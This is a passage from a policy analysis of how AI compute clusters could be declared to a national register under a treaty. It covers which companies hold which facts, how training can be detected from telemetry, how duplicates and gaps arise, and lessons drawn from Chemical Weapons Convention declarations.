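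Uptime's main argument is that the IT operators own the data, so they should be liable if it is missing. Dividing the duty would also show the Commission how much of each company's equipment is in its own buildings and how much is in rented space. This would be valuable for AI clusters because the Commission could identify one company's machines in many landlords' buildings.

Uptime suggested exempting tenants with less than 200 or 250 kW of equipment, going by the power rating on the label. By the Abilene ratio, 200 kW would supply roughly 250 H100-equivalents, about 15 times the MIRI threshold, so a treaty law would need a much lower limit. Even then, in cases like the three firms in the shared room, the building's operator would have to add up the total or report every tenant with AI chips there.

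### Cost, blame and contradictions

Three declarants will usually take more work than one. If three companies each updated the MIRI register every 90 days, a single cluster would require about 12 filings a year. At about 83 hours per quarterly report, the rate implied by the Bureau's 2024 estimate, those filings would take about 1,000 hours a year, which is far too much for a cluster of 16 chips.

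The true figure would be much lower. Most of the Bureau's hours were presumably for questions about models, and under split filing a building's operator would report only a few facts it already has. The database need not be expensive either. The German government's 2023 bill, published by the Bundestag, budgeted €200,000 to set up the national register of data centres. A reporting scheme can still be vulnerable once a government decides that it costs too much. EPA (2025) justified ending most reporting under the greenhouse-gas programme by citing savings of up to $2.4 billion for American businesses, though that programme covers whole industries and requires them to measure emissions, so counting chips could cost far less. For small clusters, one short declaration with a fallback declarant would be enough.

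Blame-shifting is a harder problem. When several companies share a duty, each can claim that another should have supplied the missing fact. The German Datacenter Association wants the responsible authority to pause the deadline during spot checks, or extend it to six months, when a data-centre operator can document that a third party is late. This is fair to the operator, but a register of AI clusters could not allow it, because two full updates would fall due within six months.

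A better rule would assign each fact to one named role and fine only that party for omitting it. A lead filer would still have to file on time, mark any gap and name the company that had not answered. It would avoid a fine only if it could show it had asked for the missing facts in writing, say, 30 days before the deadline. Some lead filers would make a weak request and hope for no reply, so the authority would have to follow up quickly with the company that withheld the facts.

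Declarations from several companies could also contradict each other. Crusoe's electricity figures might suggest 400,000 chips where Oracle declared 300,000, and the state would have to send the treaty body a number without knowing which was right. Many such differences would be innocent, since companies measure on different dates and draw the boundaries of a site differently. Supporters of a single declarant can fairly say that it would spare officials the work of resolving them.

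Having a single declarant would avoid conflicting filings, but it could also hide errors. If Oracle were the only declarant and had left out 100,000 chips, no other filing would reveal the omission. With several declarants, the law can reduce confusion by setting a common reporting date and specifying whose figure goes into the treaty register until officials have resolved a dispute. For chips, that should be the hardware operator's figure. Officials should also be wary of filings that never disagree, because companies that want to avoid disputes will compare drafts before they file.

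## What each party can know about the hardware and the work done on it

Every position so far depends on a claim about who has the facts, and those claims are easier to judge one fact at a time. The table covers ten facts that a register might include, for a site where five separate companies fill the roles and the AI developer rents whole machines. "Known" means the company has the fact from its ordinary work or its contracts, "inferable" means it could estimate the fact from what it has, and "unknown" means it would have to ask somebody else.

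| Fact | Landlord | Facility operator | Chip owner | Hardware operator | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Known: owns the site | Known: works there | Known: in its contracts | Known: installs machines there | Inferable: provider names a region |
| Power capacity | Known: building plans | Known: runs the supply | Inferable: chips' ratings | Known: contracts for it | Inferable: chips' ratings |
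| Power drawn | Inferable: capacity sets a ceiling | Known: reads the meters | Unknown: gets no readings | Known: server sensors | Inferable: sensors on rented chips |
| Chip model and count | Inferable: roughly, from power | Inferable: from power and cooling | Known: purchase records | Known: inventory | Known: for the machines it rents |
| Network layout | Unknown: inside tenants' racks | Inferable: partly, from cable routes | Unknown: not in the title papers | Known: designed it | Inferable: can time its own links |
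| Chip owner | Inferable: lenders may ask it for access | Unknown: deals with the tenant | Known: holds title | Known: bought, leased or received the chips | Unknown: deals with the operator |
| Customer identity | Unknown: knows only its own tenant | Unknown: knows who rents space | Inferable: lenders may study the rental contract | Known: signed the contract | Known: is the customer |
| Utilisation | Unknown: gets no readings | Inferable: from power | Unknown: gets no readings | Inferable: from power and traffic | Known: schedules the work |
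| Training or serving | Unknown: gets no readings | Inferable: weakly, from the pattern of the load | Unknown: gets no readings | Inferable: from traffic and usage | Known: decides it |
| Total training computation | Unknown: gets no readings | Unknown: can't separate the jobs | Unknown: gets no readings | Inferable: machine-hours set a ceiling | Known: logs its runs |

The hardware operator's column draws partly on a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six companies that rent out computing. The other columns are judgements based on what each company has to sign, pay for or maintain. Particular contracts will differ; for example, a main renter like OpenAI surely knows the building's address.

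The hardware operator knows seven of the ten facts directly, and the AI developer knows the other three. The facility operator knows only three, all of which the hardware operator also knows, so the facility operator is mainly useful as an independent check.

The chip owner also knows just three. The US export-control agency, BIS, once described a similar split in guidance on approving data centres: different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the chips, manage logical security and use the computing. It told the chips' owner to apply for approval. That may be reasonable for a permit to acquire chips, but it suits a register less well.

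### How many chips are in 100 megawatts

A landlord that had to report chips it can't see would probably start with the power it supplies. Suppose a building supplies 100 MW to computing equipment, excluding cooling. Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for its eight-chip H100 server and about 120 kW for the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 newer chips. Each newer chip performs about 2,500 trillion half-precision operations per second, or about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

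| | H100 server | GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, including its share of the server or rack | 1.28 kW | 1.67 kW |
| Chips in 100 MW | 78,400 | 60,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| H100-equivalents in 100 MW | 78,400 | 151,500 |

Two landlords could therefore honestly report computing capacities for the same building that differ by a factor of 1.9. The one who assumed H100s would report more chips but less capacity.

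The gap grows if they start from a meter reading, because equipment often draws less than its maximum. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of rated power unused and serving left about 21%. On those figures, a 100 MW reading could mean about 81,000 H100-equivalents if the building holds H100s that are training, or 2.4 times as many (192,000) if it holds GB200s that are serving users.

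Storage and networking equipment outside the racks would use some of the power and lower all these estimates. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene work out to about 124,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW, which is within the range, though its power figure probably includes cooling.

The facility operator can learn more about the hardware than a landlord who sees only an electricity bill, because it supplies the cooling and knows how much power goes to each rack. Nvidia's GB200 rack needs liquid cooling, for example, while its H100 server uses air. Cooling and power don't prove which chip a tenant has, since other makers also sell liquid-cooled racks, but together they rule out many chips.

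Power is a useful check on a declaration once the authority knows the hardware model. If a hardware operator declared 40,000 GB200s in this building, they would account for only two thirds of the 100 MW, and the operator would have to explain the rest. If the authority didn't know the model, the same reading would fit many declarations, including some false ones.

Power draw is little help in identifying the smallest covered clusters. Two H100 servers come to exactly 16 H100-equivalents, just short of what the MIRI draft covers. One eight-chip server with Nvidia's newer B200 chips comes to about 18, so it is covered by itself. It draws at most about 14 kW, but a rack of ordinary business servers can draw that much too, so a retail colocation operator would have to ask the customer or look in the cage.

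### What the hardware operator can see

In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider's own software usually lets it read how busy each chip is and its memory use, power draw and temperature. Heim and colleagues found that providers already record customers' details, which machines they rent and for how long, how much power a cluster uses and the traffic between its machines. Some also record how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. Cloud services are typically designed so that providers can't keep or inspect customers' code and data.

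When customers share a chip, the provider may see that it is busy without knowing whose work is responsible. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), such sharing hides low-level readings and makes it harder to attribute computing to a user. The problem is smaller for large AI developers, which tend to use whole machines.

In a bare-metal rental, the provider can easily tell which customer is using a server, but it has a harder time getting readings from the chips, because these normally pass through the operating system, which the customer runs. The provider can usually still read each server's power use and temperature through a small management computer on the board, which works independently of the operating system. The provider also runs the network, so it can see which machines exchange data, when and how much.

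*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at Huawei Cloud, a Chinese provider, could see which machines each tenant rented, but not how many training jobs the tenant was running or which machines each job used. Tenants generally kept their job settings private. The engineers wanted the information so they could find out why customers' jobs had slowed down.

*An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) describes a monitoring system that matches chip readings with records from network switches and ties them to individual jobs. The system relies partly on a modified version of the software that chips use to communicate. A bare-metal customer would have to agree to install this version, so the provider couldn't count on having it.

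Encrypted memory, which the industry calls confidential computing, protects a customer's code and data even from the company that runs the machine. Nvidia's recent data centre chips support it, and in the standard version of this mode Nvidia switches off the chips' detailed performance counters. The provider still knows which machines the customer uses, for how long, how much power they draw and how much network traffic they carry. Since providers don't normally read customers' memory, encryption changes little about what they know day to day and mainly stops a determined provider from finding out more.

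Encryption could even help a register, because the technology can produce a signed record of which software a machine has loaded. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using it to ensure that a machine runs only code approved by both sides, without either side seeing the other's secrets. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. A company's declaration to its own government might not require as much security.

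### Telling training from other work

Training has a regular rhythm that serving usually lacks. The chips in a training job all compute, then exchange results, and they repeat this thousands of times, often about once a second. Each step waits for the slowest chip. In serving, the work depends on when users send requests and how long the answers are. Researchers have tried to detect this difference in several kinds of records, some of which operators already keep. The results below are for operators and customers that aren't disguising anything.

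The traffic records are probably the most useful, because the evidence comes from a working platform. Jiang and colleagues' system groups chips that send data to one another, since chips in different jobs don't need to exchange data. From one minute of switch records, it sorted 2,880 chips into 19 training jobs, and the tenants confirmed the result. It also correctly identified how the customer had divided the model and data among the chips in five jobs of 1,024 chips each. However, Jiang and colleagues could check the results only for Huawei's internal tenants. The platform was built for training, and they didn't test whether the system could tell training from serving.

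In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether built-in readings from Nvidia's chips can be used to distinguish training from other work. They took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. They made 1,404 runs of training, serving and other work such as graphics and scientific computing, on nine models of chip. Their software labelled 98.2% of runs correctly as training or not training. It needed only a few seconds of data, and collecting the readings didn't measurably slow the work.

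The software caught 98.9% of training runs but wrongly labelled about 3.1% of other workloads as training. A provider with 1,000 customers who only serve models could therefore expect about 31 false alarms, and each would lead it to question a customer or send the state a mistaken report.

No test used more than eight chips at once, so the result may not hold for jobs that use thousands. The software also did worse on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one data centre chip and tested it on another, it still scored above 90%, but it often scored under 50% when they trained it on consumer chips. A provider would need training examples from the chips it runs. In a bare-metal rental, it would also need the customer to pass on the readings.

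The facility operator can judge the work only from its power use. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, while the load from serving varies with users' requests. An ordinary meter could show this difference over days. But a long scientific simulation might draw equally steady power, and so might a serving cluster that always has a queue of requests.

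A faster meter could pick up the once-a-second rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated five-minute recordings from a meter on a whole facility. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings, as long as the meter took at least two readings a second. An operator who judged each recording on its own would get about three false alarms a day. Electricity suppliers' billing meters usually record every 15 or 30 minutes, so most operators would need a new instrument or faster readings from their existing equipment.

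Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. They point out that their method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so any other load with a similar cycle would also trigger it. In their simulation, one main job had 90% of the peak power. This is realistic for a site with one big customer, but not for a colocation building with forty tenants, where the signals would mix.

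The most detailed power readings come from individual chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. But operators don't normally have such probes, and a test of one chip in a laboratory is weak evidence about a full cluster. If Abilene holds only GB200s, it has about 400,000 chips, so even a small sample would need many probes.

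Heim and colleagues cite an older study, from 2022, that used usage records from more than 3,000 jobs to identify which of ten model designs was running, with 95% accuracy. They didn't expect this result to carry over easily to real customers, who use all sorts of software, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of machine. A 5% error rate could also be too high for reports to a regulator. The newer studies have better accuracy but haven't removed these doubts.

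A provider can sometimes do without classification, because the machine-hours on an invoice set a ceiling on how much computing a customer could have used with that provider. A customer who rents 100 H100s for 30 days could perform at most about 5 × 10²³ operations, even running them at full 8-bit speed the whole time. That is half the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. With 2,000 H100s the ceiling would be about 10²⁵, so the provider could not tell from the invoice whether a banned run took place.

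For larger customers, Heim and colleagues sensibly suggest that the customer declare what it intends to do, the provider's software check the declaration against its readings, and staff follow up when the result is unclear. Errors do less harm this way because a false alarm leads to a question rather than a report. The developer also remains responsible for describing its work.

### What a party could find out, and what it may look at

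The table at the start of this section covers what companies already know, but some could find out more cheaply. A facility operator could add a question about AI chips to its form for new customers. A cloud provider could run a classifier on readings it already collects. A financing company could ask for a yearly inventory, which its contract may already entitle it to. Probes on individual chips or regular inspections of every cage would cost much more, and probably aren't worth it for a company's routine declarations.

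A party may be able to inspect hardware or data without being allowed to. A landlord with a key may have no right to enter a locked cage, except in an emergency. In an ordinary rental, a cloud provider may be able to copy a customer's memory, but its privacy terms, data protection law or, in the United States, the Stored Communications Act could forbid it to read or share what it finds. Confidentiality clauses can also restrict how a provider uses facts it has properly obtained.

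Using records about the provider's own machines is easier to justify than reading what is on them. Heim and colleagues note that providers already give records to governments in response to legally enforceable requests. Some usage readings may be harder to justify using because they could reveal details of a customer's data. The country and the contract will determine whether a provider may reuse fault-finding records to classify a customer's work. A declaration law could settle this by naming the records a provider may use and forbidding it to go further.

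What a party knows, what it could find out and what it is allowed to find out can all differ. In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider often doesn't know whether a customer is training a model. It could probably find out easily from its readings, but it may not be free to do so. In a colocation building, the operator doesn't know which chips are in a customer's cage. It could find out in five minutes by looking, but it usually isn't allowed to. People arguing over who should declare a cluster tend to mention only the test that suits them. Cloud companies stress what they don't know about customers' models, while supporters of regulation stress what those companies could find out.

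### "Knows or should know"

A law that covered only what a company actually knows would miss many of these cases. Under a "knows or should know" standard, a company is also responsible for what a reasonable company in its position would have discovered. The usual way to make this workable is to publish a list of warning signs. A company that sees one must ask questions before continuing.

US export officials use lists of warning signs, which they call red flags. The *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added one for companies that provide computing to help certain foreign customers train advanced models. BIS has since rescinded most of that rule, according to Morrison Foerster, but red flags would suit a declaration law. Those for a facility operator might include liquid cooling, very high power in one rack, or a customer that wants fast links between halls.

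Some rules go further and require parties to investigate even when nothing looks suspicious. The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, for example, calls for "rigorous" customer screening (Federal Register, 2026). In practice the two standards can be similar, and lawyers at Holland & Knight (2026) advise chip exporters and resellers to check their customers' corporate structure and headquarters thoroughly.

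The choice of standard would change who is answerable in several common situations.

| Situation | Actual knowledge | Knows or should know | Duty to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A facility operator supplies 120 kW and liquid cooling to one rack | Answerable only if it has learned of the chips | Answerable for the cluster's existence | Must ask the tenant for the model and count |
| A facility operator supplies 14 kW to a locked cage | Not answerable | Probably not answerable | Must ask every such customer |
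| A hardware operator rents out 2,000 chips that exchange data steadily for a month | Not answerable for the use | Should ask whether the customer is training | Must get a statement and check it |
| A landlord without staff has let the whole building | Not answerable | Answerable for what its lease and permits contain | Must ask the facility operator |

A "should know" standard helps most with the first row. An operator that has installed special cooling for a 120 kW rack can't credibly claim it had no idea what was inside. The standard helps much less with small clusters, where nothing looks unusual.

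The standard can make a company accountable without giving it any more information. The operator in the first row should know that a cluster exists, but it can't supply serial numbers, and its tenant may refuse to provide them, as some did in Europe. Under this standard, it therefore makes more sense to require a landlord or facility operator to alert the authority to a likely cluster than to file the full declaration.

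For hardware operators, the standard would also get stricter over time even if the law stayed the same. In 2024, a provider could reasonably say it had no reliable way to tell training from serving. If tests like Rahman and Tajdari's prove reliable on large clusters, a court might decide a reasonable provider would run them. Providers might then monitor customers more closely than lawmakers intended, or report every doubtful case to protect themselves. The law could avoid this by listing the checks a provider must make and specifying that making them is enough.

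## How the same cluster is declared twice or not at all

A register can be wrong even when the companies involved know all the facts about a cluster. Two companies may declare the same chips, which makes the national total too high, or each may leave the filing to the other, so the chips are never counted. Both mistakes can happen in the same quarter and partly cancel out, so a plausible total doesn't prove that the register is right.

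### Where duplicates come from

The most common cause of double declaration would probably be a definition that fits two companies. If a law puts the duty on whoever "operates" a cluster, both Oracle and OpenAI might declare the one in Abilene. Oracle might report 400,000 chips at a street address, while OpenAI reports a million H100-equivalents at a site it calls Stargate. Because the two filings would share neither a figure nor a name, an official could easily think they describe different clusters.

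Resale produces duplicates that are harder to spot. Suppose four cloud companies each rent 500 H100s to a reseller, which offers all 2,000 as one service. If resellers also have to declare what they offer, the authority receives five filings that add up to 4,000 chips. The reseller's figure matches none of the other four, so a search for identical entries would miss the double counting.

The same cluster can be declared twice for one period if its operator changes partway through. If a cloud company hands a cluster to a competitor on 10 May, both companies ran it during the quarter ending in June, and both could truthfully report it.

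A single company can also cause duplicates. Under the US rule proposed in 2024, each quarterly notice would have covered plans for the next six months as well as the quarter just ended. A company due to receive a cluster in September would have reported it as planned in April and July and as completed in October, and an office that added up the notices would have counted it three times. The text in the Federal Register would also have required companies to report acquiring a cluster but not giving one up, although a seller might have had to report the sale as a change to its last report.

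### Where gaps come from

Missing declarations are harder to find than duplicates, because a duplicate leaves two documents to compare. Often nobody means to hide anything. The landlord assumes the cloud company has filed, and the cloud company assumes its customer has, since the customer announced the project, so the authority receives nothing and has no reason to ask.

If a law applies its threshold to each lease, a developer can rent 48 H100s on four leases of 12 and stay under the MIRI draft's limit. Some would split their leases on purpose, but it also happens when companies add capacity in stages and sign a new lease each time. The remedy is to count all the chips that are networked together, across all leases.

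Chips can also sit in a building for months before they enter service. An operator might install 20,000 chips in March and switch on the network in July. The MIRI draft would count them from March because they are in the same place. The 2024 US proposal would not have counted them as a cluster until fast links joined them in July, though the operator might have had to report before then that it was developing one. A law that starts the duty to declare when the chips arrive on site avoids this problem.

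The last main cause is a cluster that extends over several buildings. Scher and Thiergart expected that if a treaty banned large training runs, violators would spread the work widely to avoid notice, perhaps over sites with around 5,000 chips each. Even when no one is trying to hide it, a large cluster can be left off a register because it is split between buildings.

### One cluster in two buildings

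A hypothetical cluster has 120,000 H100s on one network, with 60,000 in each of two buildings. A different landlord owns and runs each building. One cloud company owns and runs all the chips, and one AI developer rents them. The law sets a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, as the 2024 US proposal did, and specifies dense 16-bit arithmetic. "Dense" means that the figure leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

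At 990 trillion such operations per second for each H100, the cluster reaches about 1.19 × 10²⁰, which is above the threshold. Each building alone reaches only about 5.9 × 10¹⁹.

Suppose also that the country's other clusters hold 400,000 H100s and that their declarations are all correct, so the true national total is 520,000.

| Rule | Who files | Declarations | H100s declared | National total |
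|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per building | Nobody, since each building is below the threshold | 0 | 0 | 400,000 (23% too low) |
| Per network | The cloud company | 1 | 120,000 | 520,000 (correct) |
| Anyone in possession | The cloud company and the developer for all the chips, and each landlord for its own building | 4 | 360,000 | 760,000 (46% too high) |

The possession figure assumes that landlords are cautious. If each landlord reported the whole cluster, the national total would rise to 880,000. If the landlords and the developer all decided that only the cloud company possesses the chips, the total would be correct, but only because of the legal advice they happened to get.

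The per-building rule is easy to exploit. The threshold is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s, so a company could connect four buildings of 100,000 H100s each and declare none of them. The rule also gives odd results for companies that aren't trying to avoid it. If the cloud company had put 105,000 H100s in one building and 15,000 in the other, it would have had to declare only those in the first building.

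The result also depends on the number format used to measure computing speed. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a law that measured 8-bit speed would put each building over the threshold. The per-building rule would then produce two declarations that together count the chips correctly, but the register would show two clusters instead of one.

A company can also undercount. Chipmakers conventionally count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A company that counted them as one would put the entire cluster at 5.9 × 10¹⁹ and conclude that it didn't have to file even under the per-network rule. In the 2024 proposal, the US Bureau of Industry and Security told companies to count two operations and to leave out the gain from skipping zeros.

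Much of this trouble comes from the high threshold. Both buildings would be far above the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so even a per-building rule would cover all 120,000 chips. The same mistakes would then affect small clusters, such as 20 chips split between two rooms.

The per-network rule works here because fast links join the two buildings. An operator could avoid it by using links just below the speed set in the law. It might lose little performance by doing so, since Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which spreads one job over separate sites, to let many data centres act as one. The US export rule's definition of "linked data centers", in which shared work between sites is a factor, would be a sensible second test.

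### How chemical plants are divided up

States have had to solve a similar problem for chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they declare relevant industrial sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate. By the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,502 facilities, according to OPCW (2025). The convention sorts the most sensitive chemicals into three schedules, ranging from Schedule 1, for warfare agents with few peaceful uses, to Schedule 3, for chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

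The Chemical Weapons Convention's basic unit is the "plant site", which its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines as the local integration of one or more plants "under one operational control". The site includes shared facilities such as offices, utilities and warehouses. It covers whatever one management runs in one place, which can be several buildings or only part of a fenced area, so each plant has one obvious place in the register.

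Section 711.2 of the US chemical weapons regulations, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information Regarding Declaration, Reporting, and Advance Notification Requirements*, puts the duty to file on the "owner, operator, or senior management official" of a facility. At an ordinary chemical plant, these people usually work for the same company, so it hardly matters who signs. At Abilene they would work for different companies, and the "or" would let each one hope that another had filed.

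The Bureau can partly make up for missing filings by requiring any person or facility subject to the regulations to answer a request for information within 30 working days. But it has to know whom to ask. For chemicals it can start from a known industry, whereas a cluster of 20 chips could be in almost any office building.

### Shared chemical parks

Several companies often share one large chemical complex, much as Oracle and Microsoft will have neighbouring buildings in Abilene. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for industry, *“Plant” & “Plant Site” Delineation* (2006), explains how to divide such a complex. A company starts with the plant it has to declare and moves up its organisation chart until it reaches the level responsible for the budget, costs, production planning and decisions. It then includes every plant this level controls at the same location, even those with nothing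 to declare.

Operational control can be separate from ownership. A tenant whose only tie to the other businesses in the complex is a contract is not part of their plant site, even if the same parent company owns them all. A second plant across town is a separate site, even if trucks carry chemicals to it from the first.

The guide also warns against names that cover more than the declared site. In its invented example, the Global Agrochemicals division of Happy Family Chemicals runs one part of a complex in Springfield. If the company declares that part as "Happy Family Chemicals, Springfield Plant", the name is much too broad. A declaration for "Abilene" would have the same problem, because it wouldn't show whether Microsoft's chips were included.

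Most of this would transfer well to clusters. Two cloud companies in one building would each declare their own machines, so no chip would be declared twice. Both might list the same cooling equipment, because a plant site can include shared infrastructure that its management doesn't control, but that wouldn't affect the chip count.

The chemical rule that treats plants on opposite sides of town as separate sites would work badly for AI clusters. It makes sense for chemicals because a truckload that leaves the gate has left the site. But chips in two buildings can work on one job without any hardware leaving either building, and the rule would count the 120,000 H100s as two sites if the buildings were far apart. It would also count the three firms with one server each in a shared room as three sites.

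The test of control can also fit two companies. At Abilene, Oracle is responsible for the cost of the machines, but OpenAI plans what they produce, so both fit the Bureau's criteria. For counting chips, the test should be control of the hardware.

Chemical companies have a reason not to divide their sites too finely. The Bureau tells them that declaring 20 plant sites on a complex with four business groups may be hard to justify, and that they could face 20 separate inspections instead of four. A company with AI chips, however, has an incentive to divide a cluster if each part would then fall below the threshold.

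### Why exporters and importers disagree

The convention also shows what happens when two parties report the same thing. Each year, states declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they sold to or bought from each other state, and the OPCW compares the figures. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a discrepancy arises when one state declares a trade above the threshold and the other declares nothing, or when their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes, so these discrepancies are too large to come from rounding.

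| Year of the trade | Transfers above the threshold | With discrepancies | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center and the 2023 figures from the OPCW. More than two thirds of the pairs disagreed in both years, which is a poor result for a treaty in force since 1997.

The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) lists likely causes. Some states lack laws that let them collect the data, and some traders and customs officers don't know about the duty to declare. States treat mixtures differently, or mean different things by "import". Goods may leave one country in December and arrive in another in January. Clerks also make mistakes or confuse units of weight.

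Nearly all of these causes have equivalents for AI chips. A shipment might be on a truck on the last day of a 90-day period, or one company might count servers while another counts chips. Better definitions would be of limited help. In 2008, the convention's members agreed on common meanings for "import" and "export", but those guidelines are voluntary, and the discrepancy rate was still 70% fifteen years later.

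Schedule 1 chemicals have a much better record. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both sides had reported 28 of them. The small number must help, and governments watch these chemicals closely. But states also report each Schedule 1 transfer individually, whereas for the other schedules they declare only yearly totals by country. When two totals differ, they don't show which shipment is missing. This is a good reason to make companies list individual chips, even if the treaty body needs only a total.

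When two states' declarations disagree, the OPCW writes to both and encourages them to settle the discrepancy between themselves. It urges states to answer queries about their own declarations within 90 days, but this target doesn't cover discrepancies with another state. A cluster register would need a firm deadline well under 90 days, or queries about one set of declarations would still be open when the next set arrived.

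### Reconciliation step by step

Reconciliation means matching declarations from different parties to find duplicates, contradictions and gaps. For clusters, an authority could do it in six steps:

1. Give each building a site number and each cluster a permanent cluster number. A cluster that occupies two buildings has one cluster number and two site numbers.
2. Convert all the filings to the same terms. Companies report chips by model as of one common date, and the authority calculates the H100-equivalents itself.
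3. Match the filings by address. This brings together everything about one location, including filings from landlords, who have no serial numbers to offer.
4. Match them by chip serial number, and count each number once. This finds duplicates that addresses miss, such as a reseller's filing from its head office.
5. Apply any handover notices, so that each cluster has one hardware operator on the reporting date.
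6. Question the companies behind whatever is left. A landlord's filing without an operator's filing suggests a gap, and a serial number at two addresses suggests an error, a recent move or a false declaration.

In the two-building example, the possession rule led to four filings that listed a total of 360,000 chips. Addresses would link each landlord to its building. If the developer could get the serial numbers, they would show that it and the cloud company had listed the same machines. The authority would then record one cluster of 120,000 chips in two buildings. Reconciliation would not help under the per-building rule, because there would be no filings to match.

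A cluster must keep its number when it is sold. The OPCW recommends that states keep the same code for a plant site when its owner changes, and that they explain any changes after a merger or a split. Otherwise, an inspector can't tell a new site from an old one with a new name. Clusters will merge and split more often than chemical plants, because an operator can merge or split them by changing the network. When an operator joins two clusters, the authority should close both old numbers and record which new number replaced them.

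In a handover notice, both the old and the new operator would state the cluster number, the date and the serial numbers of the hardware that changed hands. The old operator would remain responsible until the authority had both signatures. This copies a useful feature of Schedule 1 transfers under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where each side reports the same transfer. The convention's rules are slower for changes of ownership, because a state doesn't have to tell the OPCW that a site has a new owner until its next declaration is due.

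The authority also has to decide how to treat a cluster that is missing from an update. Some national officials used to leave closed chemical plants out of their yearly updates, believing that this took the plants off the list. The OPCW assumed that a site without an update was still operating, and it sent inspectors to plants with nothing left to inspect. In 2008 its staff recommended that states replace the whole list every year, and wasted inspections have since declined. States now replace about 99% of the entries each year.

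A missing declaration may also be an oversight. When a site drops out of a yearly declaration, for example, the OPCW can't tell whether the site's production fell below the threshold or somebody forgot to file. An operator whose cluster has shrunk or closed should therefore have to file a short nil declaration and, if it sold the chips, name the buyer.

Even a good procedure depends on people filing on time. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 90 days after the end of each year to declare that year's activities, but only 76 of the 102 states that submitted declarations for 2023 met the deadline. States must also declare additional planned activities at least five days before they begin. According to the OPCW, many of these declarations are late, and the activity often comes to light only in the next annual declaration or during an inspection. An authority that reconciles cluster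 declarations every quarter should expect some to be missing when it starts.

### Estimating what both lists missed

If landlords and hardware operators file separately, an authority can also estimate how many clusters neither group declared. Suppose landlords list 80 clusters, operators list 70, and 60 appear on both lists. Together the lists contain 90 different clusters (80 + 70 − 60).

The operators listed 70 clusters, including 60 of the landlords' 80, or three quarters. If they also listed three quarters of the clusters that the landlords missed, their 70 are three quarters of all the clusters in the country. The total is then 70 ÷ 0.75, or about 93. The two lists together contain 90 different clusters, so about three are on neither list. Ecologists estimate fish and bird populations in the same way. They mark the animals in one catch, release them and see what share of the next catch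 has marks.

Three is only a central estimate. With lists of this length, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere between 90 and about 98. Poor matching adds further error. If officials missed three of the 60 matches because of differences in how addresses were written, the estimate would rise from 93 to 98.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that a cluster on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. Size alone can break this. Both groups will probably remember to declare a giant campus, and both may overlook a few servers in a back room. The same lists could look like this when officials separate large clusters from small ones:

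| | Landlords | Operators | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | 50 | 50 | 49 | 51 |
| Small clusters | 30 | 20 | 11 | 55 |
| Sum | 80 | 70 | 60 | 106 |

The estimate rises from 93 clusters to 106, with about 16 missing instead of three. Nearly all of the missing clusters are small. An authority should always divide the lists this way, though it can only do so for differences it knows about.

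Companies can also make the lists dependent by talking to each other. If a landlord files only because its tenant reminded it, the two lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Requiring landlords to see the operator's receipt before they supply power would have the same effect, although it is a good way to prevent gaps. Under fallback filing, landlords would declare mainly the clusters that operators had left out, so the lists would barely overlap and the estimate would be far too high. With lists of 80 and 70 and ten matches, the estimate would be 560 clusters.

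An authority that wants both the safeguards and the estimate could collect the first round of filings before either side sees what the other has declared, and then issue receipts and send reminders.

No such arrangement helps with deliberate concealment. If one company owned the buildings and ran the chips at 40 more sites, and told nobody about them, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 93. A government can also hide sites itself. Syria amended its first chemical weapons declaration 20 times as OPCW staff questioned it, adding a production facility and four research and development sites. At the end of 2024, the OPCW still had 19 unresolved issues with the declaration.

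A third list from outside the chain would be more useful against concealment. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. If a manufacturer's records showed that it had shipped 50,000 chips to a country, but the register contained only 30,000 of their serial numbers, the authority would have 20,000 chips to look for and the names of the buyers.

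## What contracts can and cannot shift

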